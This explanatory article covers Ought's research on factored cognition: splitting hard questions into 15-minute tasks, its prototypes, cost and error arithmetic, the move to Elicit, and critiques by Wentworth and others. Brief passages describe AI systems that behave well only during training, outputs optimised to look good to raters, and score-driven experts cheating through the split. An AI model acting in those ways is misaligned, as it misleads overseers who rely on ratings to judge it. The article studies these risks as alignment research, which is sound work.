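# Ought and language-model help with reasoning: splitting hard questions into small tasks for people and models

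## Ought and the problem it worked on

Ought is a small American non-profit that studied whether people and machines can answer hard questions by splitting them into many small tasks, with each worker seeing little of the whole. It ran experiments with people as the workers from 2018 to the end of 2019, and turned to language models in 2020. A language model is a program that writes by predicting which words come next, which it has learned to do from a very large body of text. Ought also built a research assistant called Elicit, which became a separate company in 2023.

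### Answers that only look good

*Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the written version of a June 2019 talk by Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, starts with a person who must choose between glasses and laser eye surgery. Doctors, former patients, and strangers on the internet know something useful about the choice. Suppose these experts care only about the score the asker gives their answers. The score might be money for a person or a reward signal for a machine. One expert advises against surgery because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another recommends it because over ten years it pays for itself in avoided costs and saved time. The asker has to choose which answer to reward, but both sound reasonable.

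Neither of the two obvious ways to check an expert's answer helps much. The asker could wait to see how things turn out, but that can take years, and even then the result may be hard to interpret. The asker could also go through the expert's reasoning, but the expert knows more than the asker. Stuhlmüller called such tasks open-ended and contrasted them with closed tasks, where anyone can see whether the job is done. Persuading Bob to buy a book is closed, since the test is whether he pays, but finding a book that will help him is open-ended, because someone first has to work out what help would mean for him.

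The same difficulty arises in training AI. Developers train language models partly on human approval. People compare two outputs and mark the better one, and training makes outputs of the preferred kind more likely. Approval is a decent stand-in for quality as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. When they can't, training favours whatever looks good to them, and a plausible wrong answer can score as highly as a right one. Ought (2020), in announcing a round of donations, pointed to a cruder version of this approach already in wide use: systems that optimise for retweets or video views, "signals that look appealing instead of actually being good".

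A more serious form of the worry appears in Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session from August 2022. Ought's staff pointed to an argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra about systems in which every part is tuned to raise human ratings. Such ratings can't distinguish a system with good goals from one that behaves well only during training.

In the eye-surgery story, Stuhlmüller deliberately assumed that experts care only about their score, since a method that works on such people should also work on those with better motives. He set aside the separate risk that a trained system ends up pursuing something other than the score, which no scoring rule fixes by itself.

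### Small tasks and visible steps

Ought proposed working up from questions whose answers the asker can judge. Someone who can't say whether surgery is wise can still read the ten most relevant Reddit posts and check whether an expert has correctly listed the factors in them. With enough such answers, the asker may be able to judge the answer to a harder question, such as which factors matter at all, and then the overall advice.

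A decomposition is a way of splitting a question into sub-questions, with a rule for combining their answers. "Can we afford this flat?" splits into questions about income, the mortgage payment and other spending, and the rule is to subtract the payment and other spending from income. Context is the information a person or model can see while doing one task. A stand-in doctor with only a one-page referral letter has a narrower context than a family doctor who has known the patient for twenty years.

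Ought uses the term "factored cognition" for doing complex thinking through many small, mostly independent tasks, and also for the open question of how far this approach can go. A crude everyday example is a group of friends planning a trip, where one checks trains, another checks visas, and a third, who has looked up neither, puts the plan together. This works well if the tasks are separable, but badly if the cheap train only runs on the day the visa expires and nobody sees both facts.

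Ought's *Factored Cognition* gives a practical reason for insisting on narrow contexts, even though they make the work harder. Training a machine to deliberate requires examples of deliberation, and the only concrete way Ought knew to get them was to record people taking explicit actions on small tasks. A machine could imitate those actions, and many copies of it could then work together. Stuhlmüller, writing on the forum LessWrong as stuhlmueller, later added a second reason. If the larger context isn't available at a given step, the written input to that step must contain the argument, so the visible reasoning is more likely to be what produced the conclusion.

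In 2022 Ought made its slogan out of a related distinction, between outcome-based training and process supervision. Outcome-based training gives a model feedback only on its final results. Process supervision checks or rewards the steps the model took to reach them, as when a teacher marks a student's working rather than the answer. *Updates*, Ought's running list of announcements, places machine-learning systems on a spectrum between the two and Ought on the side of process.

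### Experiments with people, 2018 and 2019

Stuhlmüller used the title "president and founder" in 2019. Jungwon Byun joined as chief operating officer in June of that year, and by 2022 both used the title cofounder. Ought's first large outside funding came in May 2018 from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The foundation's *Ought — General Support (2018)* lists $525,000 for "a new organization" and mentions a further grant from Paul Christiano, then one of its technical advisors.

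Ought's 2018 programme had two parts. The first was factored cognition, with a technical review in March and then two pieces of prototype software for breaking questions into trees of sub-questions. The second, with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tested whether a machine could predict the judgement a person would reach after long thought, after learning mostly from quick judgements. This second project went poorly, and in its July 2018 update Ought admitted that it had taken a lot of labour, including about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's own time, for little scientific gain. Ought also concluded that results from a convenient stand-in task may not carry over to the setting one cares about, a lesson that came up again later.

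Group experiments followed in the autumn. Then, in March 2019, Ought changed what its participants were splitting up. Until then they had broken a task into parts in order to do it. Now they broke up the job of judging answers that somebody else had produced, which Ought called factored evaluation. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains the switch at some length:

- If experts can already produce good answers, one should use those answers and not rebuild them from fragments.
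- Checking is often easier than doing. A finished Sudoku takes a moment to verify.
- Splitting any interesting task in order to do it required enormous trees of work.
- A learner that can't copy its examples exactly needs to know which of its imperfect attempts is better. Judging answers supplies that score, and a set of demonstrations does not.

Later results weakened the third reason. By October Ought was reporting that the trees got too large in factored evaluation as well, and it acknowledged that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably, even on questions about short texts. The fourth reason has held up better because it concerns what a training signal has to contain and doesn't depend on the experimental results.

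Language models were not yet a strong alternative. In the same update, Ought described a system built on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released that year. The system split trivia questions into parts, searched Google for each part and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly. On a second task, estimating unusual quantities such as the number of cells in a tiny frog, the model split the question the same way a person did 15% of the time. Ought called this weak initial evidence.

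### Christiano's case for Ought

In July 2019, Christiano publicly argued for supporting Ought, calling it "one of the most promising projects working on AI alignment", as Ought quoted him. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. His argument was roughly that developers train a machine-learning system by repeatedly adjusting it to raise a measurable score, so in the best case the system behaves like an expert whose pay depends on that score. Someone therefore has to design a score that rewards an expert most for revealing what it knows. Christiano argued that researchers could already study this with human experts, before machines were good enough to take part. He wanted such experiments working at scale by the time machines could join them, and he expected to learn enough along the way to revise the scheme heavily or abandon it.

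Christiano had a second argument that depends less on any theory of AI. It is easier to hire someone to run a conference that gets high approval ratings than one that helps participants work out how to get what they want. If AI makes work with measurable results much easier but doesn't do the same for other work, society ends up with a lot more of the measurable kind. Christiano said he was more confident that this problem was real than that the field understood alignment correctly, though without the link to AI it would not have been his highest priority.

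A reader asked him whether economists had already dealt with this problem. He said they hadn't really. The literature on incentives usually assumes that the truth eventually comes out, perhaps at a cost. Working institutions rely on trusted experts, a trusted person who can follow an expert's explanation, or observation of what succeeds. He knew of none that did well without any of these, and he thought powerful AI would push many decisions toward that situation.

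This is a good argument that the problem matters and that the experiments were worth running. It gives little reason to expect that splitting up the evaluation would solve the problem, and Christiano didn't claim otherwise. He also wasn't a neutral judge, since he sat on Ought's board and gave it money, as he disclosed, and factored cognition is a central component of his own proposal for training safe AI.

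### The turn to language models

Ought finished the factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and published a technical report on them in January 2020. The next month it announced $3.8 million in donations, which included $2,593,333 from Open Philanthropy, $900,000 from Christiano, $150,000 from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and $100,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (Ought, 2020).

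Ought used the money to build software. Elicit began in 2020 as a tool for judgmental forecasting, which means putting probabilities on future events when no statistical model is adequate. That October, Ought (2020) presented forecasting as both useful in itself and "a proving ground for aligned delegation of thinking". Users still did most of the work at that point.

Ought's staff said in the AMA that they moved on from forecasting because they had realized that the bottleneck for many forecasts was the research and reasoning behind the number. In December 2020, according to the dated list of posts in LessWrong's *Ought*, Byun was looking for people to test a research assistant built on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Its first proper use was for literature reviews. Ought's *Elicit* gives three reasons for this choice: reviewing literature has well-developed methods, one has to know the state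 of a field before extending it, and researchers most wanted help there.

Ought seems never to have published a full explanation of why it gave up the experiments with people, and no entry in its list of updates is devoted to the decision. The nearest thing is an answer its staff gave in the AMA, more than two years later. They wrote that choosing a task to test, such as reasoning about essays, exam questions or film reviews, had been about as hard as choosing the method. After a failure they often couldn't tell whether the task needed more simplifying or the idea was wrong, and their findings "seemed brittle". They thought a product with real users would settle which tasks mattered. They added that they liked building things, and that somebody has to take alignment ideas from theory into practice at some point.

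That is believable, partly because it repeats the July 2018 complaint about stand-in tasks, made when Ought had no product to defend. But if the results depended so heavily on the choice of task, they are weak evidence for or against factored cognition, and the change of course shouldn't count as a verdict on the idea.

### Two aims and a company

Throughout this work, Ought wanted both a way to train AI that people could trust on questions where nobody can check the answers and a tool that would help people think right away. At the end of 2018, Ought conceded that it had not been clear about how far it was a research lab and how far it aimed to build a product.

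The aims overlap, since both need reasoning laid out in steps that a person can inspect, but they have different standards of success. A training method has to work even when a capable system is trying to fool the judge, while a research assistant only has to do better than whatever the researcher would have used instead. In August 2022, Ought claimed roughly ten thousand users a month for Elicit. If those users were satisfied, that would be good evidence that the tool was useful, but almost no evidence that the training method worked.

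Ought's staff acknowledged the tension in the AMA, writing that they may learn nothing new about alignment from building the most useful feature for users, and that the best fix for a product problem could just be a bigger model. They judged the combination a net benefit so far, but the staff member answering imagined that good choices would be harder "if we were a for-profit".

About a year later, most of them worked at Elicit, now a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company with a stated public purpose in its charter. In September 2023 Ought (2023) announced that it had sold its intellectual property to Elicit. Ought's board, made up of Christiano and the researchers Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt, made the decision with an independent valuation and said that its members had no conflicts of interest in the new company. It also said that Elicit could raise money and grow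 in a way that Ought could not, and that the shares Ought received made the sale financially prudent for the non-profit too.

Ought had received $5 million from the Future Fund and over $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to *Ought*, a reference page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The new company, Elicit, started with $9 million from investors, led by the venture fund Fifty Years. It claimed more than 200,000 researchers as monthly users at the time and said it shared Ought's mission of scaling up good reasoning, "starting with researchers".

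Most of Ought's staff moved to Elicit. The board expected Ought to operate minimally for the next few years and said that Ought might resume activities if Elicit returned profits to its investors. In January 2026, the sale was still the newest entry in Ought's list of updates.

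## How a hard question is split into small tasks

Ought worked out its basic design in the first half of 2018, before it ran any experiments with groups. It published a survey of the possible parts in March, and Stuhlmüller presented the design to researchers in Berkeley and Oxford in April and May.

Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* starts from a single worker, H, a helpful person who studied computer science, has no other special knowledge and is available for 15 minutes. H gets a task as a piece of text, types an answer before the time is up, and leaves for good. H can't say how to invest $100,000 to achieve the most social good, but can read three sentences and say whether the first two imply the third, or look at the first step of a plan and think of one way it could go wrong. Ought wanted to know whether many such answers, combined in the right way, could produce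 good investment advice.

Ought made three simplifying assumptions: every worker wants to help, nobody works for more than 15 minutes, and everyone has the same background knowledge. The first is a large simplification, because Ought's own account of the problem starts with experts who care only about their score. Ought treated incentives as a separate problem so that it could focus on how to split questions.

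### Workspaces, budgets and pointers

A workspace is the record in which one worker handles one question. The worker can reply, write notes, or ask a sub-question. Each sub-question opens a new workspace, where a different worker has the same three options, so the questions form a tree with the original at its root. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* demonstrates this with 351 × 5019. The worker at the root asks for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, then asks for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. Finally, the worker asks for the sum of these two numbers and 5019, and replies 1,761,669.

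Workers can't talk to each other. Information travels down the tree in questions and back up in answers. Because everyone leaves after a few minutes, nobody builds up an understanding of the problem that is missing from the written record. Ought hoped to train machines on that record.

If a worker's 15 minutes keep running while they wait for the answer to a sub-question, the whole tree has to finish within the root worker's time limit. If the clock stops, the waiting worker gets extra time to think. Ought preferred to stop the clock and have somebody else take over the workspace when the answer arrives. The new worker has the notes and the answers so far, but anything the previous worker didn't write down is lost.

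Each workspace has a budget of calls to workers, which keeps the tree of sub-questions from growing forever. Whoever asks a sub-question decides how much of the budget it may use. For example, someone with 100 calls might give a sub-question 40. If answering it takes only 25, the other 15 go back to the workspace, which then has 75 left.

When a question is about something too large to include in it, such as a whole book, the question can include a pointer instead. A pointer is a reference, written #1 or #2, that a worker can open to see the contents or pass on unread. A worker summarising a novel might open a pointer and find the first few sentences, followed by another pointer to the rest. In 2022, Ought gave a similar example of fact-checking a research paper. The question "Was this a double-blind study?" leads to a question about whether there was a placebo, then to a search for paragraphs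 that mention placebos. Finally, a worker who has a single paragraph says whether it states that there was a placebo.

Stuhlmüller described all this more exactly with two functions. A context, in this stricter sense, is a fixed snapshot of a workspace, as one worker sees it at one moment. The human policy H takes a context *c* and returns an action *a*, such as asking a particular sub-question. The transition function T takes the context and the action and returns a set of new contexts:

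H(*c*) = *a*  
T(*c*, *a*) = {*c*₁, *c*₂, …}

If the action is to ask a sub-question, T returns two contexts: the old workspace with a reference to the new sub-question added, and a fresh workspace for the sub-question. Applying H and then T repeatedly grows the tree. H has no memory in this description, so two workers who see the same context should do the same thing. Real people won't always do so, but much of Ought's plan for saving labour relied on treating them as if they would.

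### A worked example

Ought used the question "How many US dimes would it take to fill a bathtub?" and gave the volume of a dime as 0.34 cubic centimetres. The workers and the other figures below are illustrative.

| Worker | What the worker sees | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | The root question and an empty workspace | Notes "divide the tub's volume by a dime's volume" and asks for both volumes |
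| Ben | "What is the volume of a US dime?" | Replies "0.34 cubic centimetres" |
| Chloe | "How much water does an ordinary bathtub hold? Give a low and a high figure." | Replies "150 to 300 litres" |
| Dev | The root question, Anna's note and both answers | Converts litres to cubic centimetres and asks "What are 150,000 and 300,000 divided by 0.34?" |
| Ed | The division question | Replies "About 441,000 and 882,000" |
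| Farah | The root question, the note and all three answers | Replies "Between 440,000 and 880,000 dimes" |

Ben doesn't know that anyone is filling a bathtub. Chloe doesn't know that the tub is for coins, and Ed doesn't know what his numbers measure. Farah sees Chloe's figures but not how Chloe got them.

The answer is also too high, because coins tipped into a tub leave gaps. If the gaps take up 40% of the space, the right range is about 265,000 to 530,000. Ben, Chloe and Ed answered their questions correctly. Only someone working on the root question could have noticed the problem, and Anna's note pointed Dev and Farah toward the division.

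Ought expected this kind of trouble. If the person at the top splits the question badly, the whole answer is wrong, however careful everyone else is. One remedy was to keep workspaces open after the first reply. A workspace would start with the answer "I don't know", and a series of workers would each either make a small improvement or pass. When an answer changed, the software would mark the workspaces that relied on it as out of date so that someone would revisit them. A later worker could then add a question about gaps between coins without starting over.

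Ought also considered letting a worker ask for a pointer to the entire tree, and then ask sub-questions about whether anything in it had gone wrong. But checking a large tree through 15-minute tasks may itself take a very large tree. *Networks of Workspaces*, Ought's plan for building the system in stages, warns that trees may need such checking before they are big enough to do it, in which case "we are in trouble."

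### Asking how to approach the question

Anna could instead have started as a worker does in Ought's version of the example, by asking "What are a few different ways we could approach the task #1?", where #1 points to the bathtub question. The reply, #2, is a list of five approaches. The worker then asks for each approach in #2 to be applied to #1 and gets back five results.

Suppose one of the five is to find out how many dimes fill a one-litre jug, then multiply by the number of litres in the tub. The resulting tree doesn't include a question about the volume of a dime or a division step. The count also accounts for the gaps between coins, since the dimes lie loose in the jug. If the jug holds about 1,750 dimes, the answer is between 262,500 and 525,000. A worker who compares this with the result of dividing the volumes will see that one of them is far off, and can ask why.

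This is a meta-question, meaning that its answer is a way of splitting the original question. Stuhlmüller thought it was in some ways the most important example in his talk. A system that relies on whoever opens the root workspace to think of a good split can't do much better than that person's first idea. A meta-question can have its own budget and tree of workers, and the more of that budget they use, the more the plan for the original question may change. Workers can also go up another level and ask how to look for good approaches.

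Ought also described a more extreme version, meta-execution, in which a tree of workers decides each action. A person would then never deal with the bathtub question directly, only with questions such as what action to take in the context behind pointer #1. Ought left meta-execution out of its planned system because meta-execution would take a lot of work before it could do anything useful, and the basic system had to run smoothly first.

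### What a tree costs

Ought introduced the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that you get its answer immediately. Alone, you probably couldn't learn enough in 15 minutes to answer a question about supersymmetry if you had never heard of that field of physics. With 100 copies helping, you could do a lot more. Making a question-answerer more capable in this way is called amplification. A second step gives each copy 100 copies of its own.

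The assistants in the thought experiment are free, but real people have to be paid. Two steps produce 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 workspaces. At 15 minutes each, that is about 2,525 hours on one question, well over a year for someone working full time. A third step brings the total to 1,010,101 workspaces and about 252,500 hours. These figures assume that everybody uses the whole allowance, and a tight budget would lower them. Thousands of people working at once would finish sooner, but the total hours would stay the same.

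Ought deliberately accepted trees of tasks that would take a great deal of work to complete. Stuhlmüller gave the example of working out whether one sentence contradicts another without relying on any worker's knowledge of the language. The procedure would build up the meaning of each sentence from every possible pair of its phrases, which is too much work to do by hand. He was happy with such procedures as long as every step was right, because he expected a trained machine to replace most of the tree, so that nobody would ever run it in full.

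### Three ways to save labour

The simplest way to save work is to reuse recorded answers. Before the software shows a context to a worker, it checks whether anyone has already seen the same one and, if so, repeats what that person did. Pointers make this far more useful. For example, a worker who gets the question "What is the length of list #1?" asks whether the list is empty, learns that it isn't, asks for the length of the rest, and adds one. Another worker gets the same question about an empty list and replies 0. Neither opens the pointer to see what is on the list, so the software can repeat their actions for a list of names, prices or chapters.

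Reuse fails when a context is even slightly new. The next idea was to train a model to predict what a person would do in new contexts, and to have it abstain and hand the context to a person when its confidence was low. Its decisions about when to abstain would have to be very accurate, because errors accumulate over a long sequence of actions. If the model gets 1% of its actions wrong, and the errors are independent, a sequence of 100 actions is free of errors only about 37% of the time.

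Ought had tried to study this problem separately in its 2018 project on predicting slow judgements, which went badly. Participants repeatedly estimated the probability that various statements were true, with more time to think at each attempt. Ought reported that two of the researchers tried to predict the slow judgements by hand and did about as well as a simple model. The data may have held little that anyone could learn, which would make the project a poor test of whether a model can abstain when it should.

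To make large trees practical, a model has to replace whole branches, because replacing single workers here and there wouldn't save enough time. Even if a good imitator took over 90% of the workspaces, the tree with two steps of amplification would still need around 250 hours of human work, and the tree with three steps would need more than 25,000.

That is the job of distillation, which means training one fast model to reproduce the answers of a slower group of cooperating workers. Christiano's proposal alternates it with amplification, and the combination is known as iterated distillation and amplification. Ought described the procedure as a loop:

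1. Start with a fast model that knows nothing.
2. Let a person answer questions, with the model available to answer sub-questions.
3. Train the model to give the answers that the person and the model gave together.
4. Return to step 2 with the improved model.

If each person can ask 100 sub-questions, the first round of the loop starts with a useless model, so the person in effect works alone and the model learns to imitate one person with 15 minutes. In the second round, the person can ask 100 of these imitations, and the model learns to answer like a person with 100 assistants. In the third, it learns to answer like the whole tree of 10,101 workspaces. Each training example takes 15 minutes of a person's time and 100 calls to the model, instead of the 2,525 hours people would need to work through the whole tree.

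Ought also explained why one couldn't just train a model on hard questions and their answers. People supply those answers, so the training data can be no better than what people can produce. In the loop, the person's answers can improve each round because the assistants improve.

All this depends on the model copying the slow system faithfully. If the first model learns a bad habit, that habit can appear in any of the 100 answers a person relies on in the next round, and the next model can then learn it too. The saving also disappears if the model needs an enormous number of examples, a problem Stuhlmüller set aside in his talk. He thought distillation on rich subjects would need much better machine learning than existed in 2018, and that even with better machine learning it would almost certainly not work for some subjects.

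Ought attempted only part of this plan. Its March survey excluded all kinds of automation, as well as the question of how to pay and motivate workers of differing ability, though its software could later reuse recorded answers. At the end of 2018, distillation was still only planned. Ought had no machine-learning project of its own under way, but it had begun to collaborate on one with Will Saunders, a student at the University of Toronto.

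### Patchwork, Mosaic and Affable

Ought wrote three prototypes in 2018. *Patchwork*, a command-line Python program by Ben Weinstein-Raun, follows the design most closely. It shows the user one context at a time, with the question, a scratchpad and any sub-questions asked so far. The user has four commands: ask a sub-question, rewrite the scratchpad, unlock a pointer, or reply. Answers to sub-questions stay locked until the user opens them, so the user can include an answer in another question without reading it or even waiting for it to arrive. The program records what the user does in each context and repeats it when an identical context comes up.

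Patchwork had no budgets, so it needed a separate check to stop its automated actions from looping forever. If workers could see a budget, though, the software could reuse far fewer answers, because the same question with 80 calls left and with 90 calls left would count as two contexts. Ought suggested rounding the displayed budget to the nearest power of ten, or hiding it behind a pointer. Patchwork also had no way to mark a sub-question as failed, so a user could end up asking "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?"

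Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber built Mosaic, a web app for creating and editing trees of questions with pointers. The first version couldn't divide work among several users. Ought thought a human manager could do this, but the job was harder than expected, so the developer Zak Miller wrote a scheduler. It kept two people from working in the same workspace, spread the work evenly over the root questions, and made sure sub-questions came before the questions that depended on them. Miller also added time budgets and limits on how many characters could go in and out of a workspace.

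Ought also added participants it called oracles, who had full background information and no budget limit. They directly answered sub-questions that ordinary participants could obviously have split further. Ought added them because reading-comprehension questions that took one person five to ten minutes took at least an hour or two when split up. Oracles saved time, but a tree that includes them is no longer a test of whether workers with narrow contexts can do the whole job.

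Affable succeeded Patchwork in late 2018. Derek Elkins wrote it in Haskell, a functional programming language. It works much like an interpreter that prompts a person whenever it lacks the code for the next step, and it can export the recorded actions as a fairly readable program. Elkins tested it on the lambda calculus, a tiny formal language that can express any computation. After he worked through two short expressions by answering questions, Affable could evaluate any other expression without him, which he confirmed by reading the exported code.

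This demonstration of reuse is impressive, but the lambda calculus is about the most favourable case possible. It has a few exact rules, and once a person has applied each of them, the program has nothing more to learn from that person. A question about investing $100,000, by contrast, keeps producing contexts that nobody has seen before.

Ought's Mosaic app let a group work together but had no automation. Patchwork and Affable did, but they were command-line prototypes. By July 2018, Ought suspected that it should have put off Mosaic until it had settled the concepts in Patchwork, since large parts of Mosaic would need rewriting. At the end of the year, it still planned to merge the programs into one app.

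### Corrections to the talk

When the text of his talk appeared online later in 2018, Stuhlmüller commented that he would now use the term "factored cognition" only for the research question, which is "not an approach to alignment on its own". Even if splitting worked, one would still need a way to use it to train aligned AI, such as the rest of Christiano's scheme. Splitting would also be useful outside alignment, for example in tools for delegating work to other people.

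Stuhlmüller also admitted that he had mixed up several ideas. In the talk he had argued that if people supervise a machine's thinking, any bad outcome would have to come through steps they had endorsed. This holds for a machine that works in an open workspace and takes one approved step at a time, but not for a distilled model. The tree has far too many steps to copy, so a distilled model learns only to match the tree's answers to its questions. He suggested using interpretability research, which tries to work out what goes on inside a neural network, to find out whether such a model reasons as the tree would.

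This is a serious concession, because visible steps were a large part of the appeal of splitting, and distillation, which makes very large trees practical, hides them again. It also means that splitting a question into tiny pieces is pointless if one person could have answered it alone and only the final answer goes into the training data. Splitting is useful when the tree can reach answers that no single worker could.

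Stuhlmüller came to describe distillation in terms of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from a score, because he thought imitation alone probably wouldn't be competitive. He later connected this with Ought's move to factored evaluation in 2019, which was meant to supply such a score.

His last correction was that there was "a bit of a sleight of hand" in illustrating the method with problems like a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation such as the bathtub one, because everyone who works on the bathtub problem already knows what a volume is. To get far beyond what its workers could do alone, a tree of tasks would need general procedures for learning new concepts and reasoning with them, which he thought were harder to get right. Someone who solves a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook has usually spent weeks on the earlier chapters, and Stuhlmüller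 had said in the talk that he wasn't sure how people with 15 minutes each could replace those weeks of study.

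## Theoretical arguments for and against splitting

### Any algorithm will run

A tree of workspaces can run any algorithm if its budget is large enough. To illustrate this, Ought suggested in the 2018 talk that the workers could act as an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. An interpreter for a simple programming language needs only a few rules, such as looking up what a name stands for or applying a function to a value. One worker can apply one rule in a few minutes, and pointers serve as the computer's memory. Elkins did this on a small scale when he taught Affable the lambda calculus.

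So if a tree fails on some problem, it's because the workers didn't come up with the right program through short tasks, not because the tree can't run it.

Universality means that a tree of workers can run any algorithm, but it doesn't show what Ought wanted to know, which was whether thinking divides into small pieces that also mean something to the people doing them. One person with a rulebook, unlimited paper and unlimited time can also run any algorithm, but they would need someone to write the right rulebook before they could give good investment advice. Workers could even run a large language model by hand, since its calculations are mostly multiplications and additions. After a very long time the tree would produce the model's answer, but no worker would have any idea why it came out that way.

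Stuhlmüller put the open question in two parts. The first is whether many short tasks can match one person working for a long time on essentially all important problems. The second is whether, if they can, a big enough budget would let them surpass every other systematic way of solving problems.

### Study, hunches and sleep

Ought looked for problems that splitting seemed likely to fail on. Some require concepts that take months to learn. Others require judgement that people can't put into words, or an insight that comes only after long immersion. An exercise from the middle of an algebra textbook can involve all three.

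Suppose the exercise is to prove that every group with a prime number of members is cyclic. A group is a set with an operation that combines its members and obeys a few rules. A group is cyclic if repeatedly combining one of its members with itself produces all the others. The proof is short for anyone who remembers that the size of any group inside a finite group divides the size of the whole (Lagrange's theorem). Any member other than the identity (the one that leaves others unchanged) produces a group inside the original when repeatedly combined with itself. This inner group has more than one member and its size divides a prime, so it must be the whole group.

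Workers with 15 minutes each could check this proof after looking up the definitions, but finding it is harder. A student who has worked through the earlier chapters sees the word "prime" and thinks of Lagrange's theorem, but a worker who first read about groups ten minutes ago doesn't. Workers could ask whether each earlier result in the book helps, which takes 200 questions if there are 200 results. If a proof needs three results in the right order, they might have to try up to about 8 million sequences, unless they can tell when a partial proof is making progress, which students learn to do through exercises.

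Stuhlmüller tentatively proposed translating the relevant parts of the textbook into a large structure of pointers that encodes their meaning, so that later workers could ask whether one proposition implies another. He admitted that this resembled "Good Old-Fashioned AI", the long effort to capture thinking in hand-written symbols and rules. He said Ought's main advantage was that it could accept procedures that take exponential amounts of work. If distillation works, that would help with the 8 million sequences, but not with a step that nobody knows how to write down.

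Judging evidence often relies on rules of thumb that are hard to explain. Someone who checks a politician's claim, for example, uses them to gradually adjust an overall impression. A student does something similar when a textbook exercise says to "prove or disprove" a statement about groups. The student tries a few small groups and gets a feeling for whether the statement is true. A tree of small tasks can test the same groups and count the successes, though somebody still has to decide how strongly four successes support the statement. Splitting might do fairly well on this exercise because the count replaces part of the feeling, but a politician's claim doesn't usually come with small cases to test.

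Immersion can help people solve problems: they sometimes give up on a puzzle, go to bed, and know the answer the next day. No worker in a tree spends that long on the exercise. If the student's mind was unconsciously trying combinations overnight, the tree can try them explicitly, though with more work. But if the student suddenly pictured the group as the rotations of a regular polygon, some worker has to think of that picture, and asking for "other ways to look at this" may or may not produce it.

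None of this proves that splitting fails on such problems. Stuhlmüller was relatively optimistic about causal reasoning. This fits the general pattern, because researchers already have algorithms for causal reasoning whose steps make sense one at a time.

### Errors and votes

Even with the right program, a large tree gives its workers many chances to make a mistake. Like the imitating model, people who get 1% of their steps wrong complete a sequence of 100 steps correctly only 37% of the time.

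An obvious remedy is to give each step to three people who don't confer and take the majority answer. At least two of them now have to be wrong for the step to fail, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

The chance that all 100 steps succeed is then about 97%, for three times the work. Bigger trees need more votes. The right-hand column below uses the tree of 10,101 workspaces that two steps of amplification can produce, and counts each workspace as one step.

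| Answers per step | 100 steps all succeed | 10,101 steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | Practically never |
| 3 | 97% | 5% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 91% |

Voting can therefore remove independent errors with little extra work, and researchers have since used it to get language models through runs of a million steps. But it requires answers that can be compared, such as numbers or a yes or no, so it can't find a majority among three different plans for investing $100,000.

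Shared errors are a bigger problem. Suppose half of the 1% error rate comes from steps so misleading that everybody gets them wrong in the same way. With three votes, the chance that all 100 steps succeed falls from 97% to about 60%. A thousand votes would raise it only to about 61%, because the extra voters make the same mistake. In the bathtub example, anyone who reads Anna's note will divide the two volumes and forget the gaps between the coins.

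This complicates Ought's plan to reuse answers. To the extent that workers who see the same context are interchangeable, asking several of them wastes time.

### The comparison with companies

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the many organisations that already split up mental work have a discouraging record. His main target was HCH, which he called "The Infinite Bureaucracy". HCH is Christiano's idealised version of amplification, in which the tree of copies never ends. Wentworth also warned that his critique was a deliberately one-sided rant and that his considered opinions were usually kinder.

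Wentworth argued that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows that people are bad at dividing up problems. Defenders of HCH say that its members all want to help, while real bureaucrats play politics. Wentworth replied that most real bureaucrats are decent people who honestly try to help, but good intentions don't give them coordination or good interfaces between one person's work and the next. He gave the example of a business owner who knows no law and needs a contract from a lawyer who doesn't know what she wants from it. He expected an owner who was also a legal expert to end up with a much better contract, even though people have had centuries, and plenty of financial motive, to close the gap between client and lawyer. Ought's relay experiment, in which people took short turns at programming puzzles, failed in the way he would have predicted.

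Wentworth accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide work well. But he objected that an alignment method based on splitting has to handle nearly every problem it meets, and a single sub-problem that people can't divide may make the whole method fail. An engineer who agreed with him described teams of ten whose members had to explain things to each other constantly, because changing an algorithm is sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser. The engineer expected the same project to collapse if a hundred people each spent a tenth of the time on it.

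Wei Dai, who was also sceptical of HCH, thought Wentworth was overconfident. He argued that most of the inefficiency in economists' models of firms and markets comes from people having different interests, so the troubles of real companies may not carry over to a tree of identical, cooperative workers. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal. A story from another participant supports him. Early in the pandemic, the members of a shared house trusted each other to be honest but still spent hours each week negotiating rules about risk. They eventually agreed to pay the house a dollar per unit of exposure instead, so they no longer had to work out in detail how every activity affected everyone else.

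The AI researcher Rohin Shah made what is probably the best reply. If copies of one model do every job, developers can work out an elaborate protocol once and every copy will know it, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted the point but said that, if so much depends on it, it should be central to the proposals and people should be testing it now. Shah also argued that a large enough bureaucracy could use strategies no human organisation has available, and a hundred rounds of amplification, with two sub-questions per worker, approximate one with 2¹⁰⁰ workers. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He also worried that in one that large, some worker will ignore the question and send up an urgent message for the person at the top, which others will pass on if it is catchy enough, whether or not it is true.

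Wentworth assumes that the parts of most important problems affect each other in ways nobody can list in advance, so the workers need overlapping knowledge. Shah's argument holds only if a protocol can pass whatever matters from one worker to the next. The bathtub question fits either view, since dividing the bathtub's volume by a coin's ignores the gaps between coins, while working from the number of coins that fill a one-litre jug accounts for them.

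Companies seem to be better evidence against very fine splitting than against splitting in general. They do things no individual could, but their employees stay in jobs for years and hold many meetings.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The workers in these arguments mean well. Ought's original problem, however, was about experts who care only about their score, and such experts can use the split itself to cheat.

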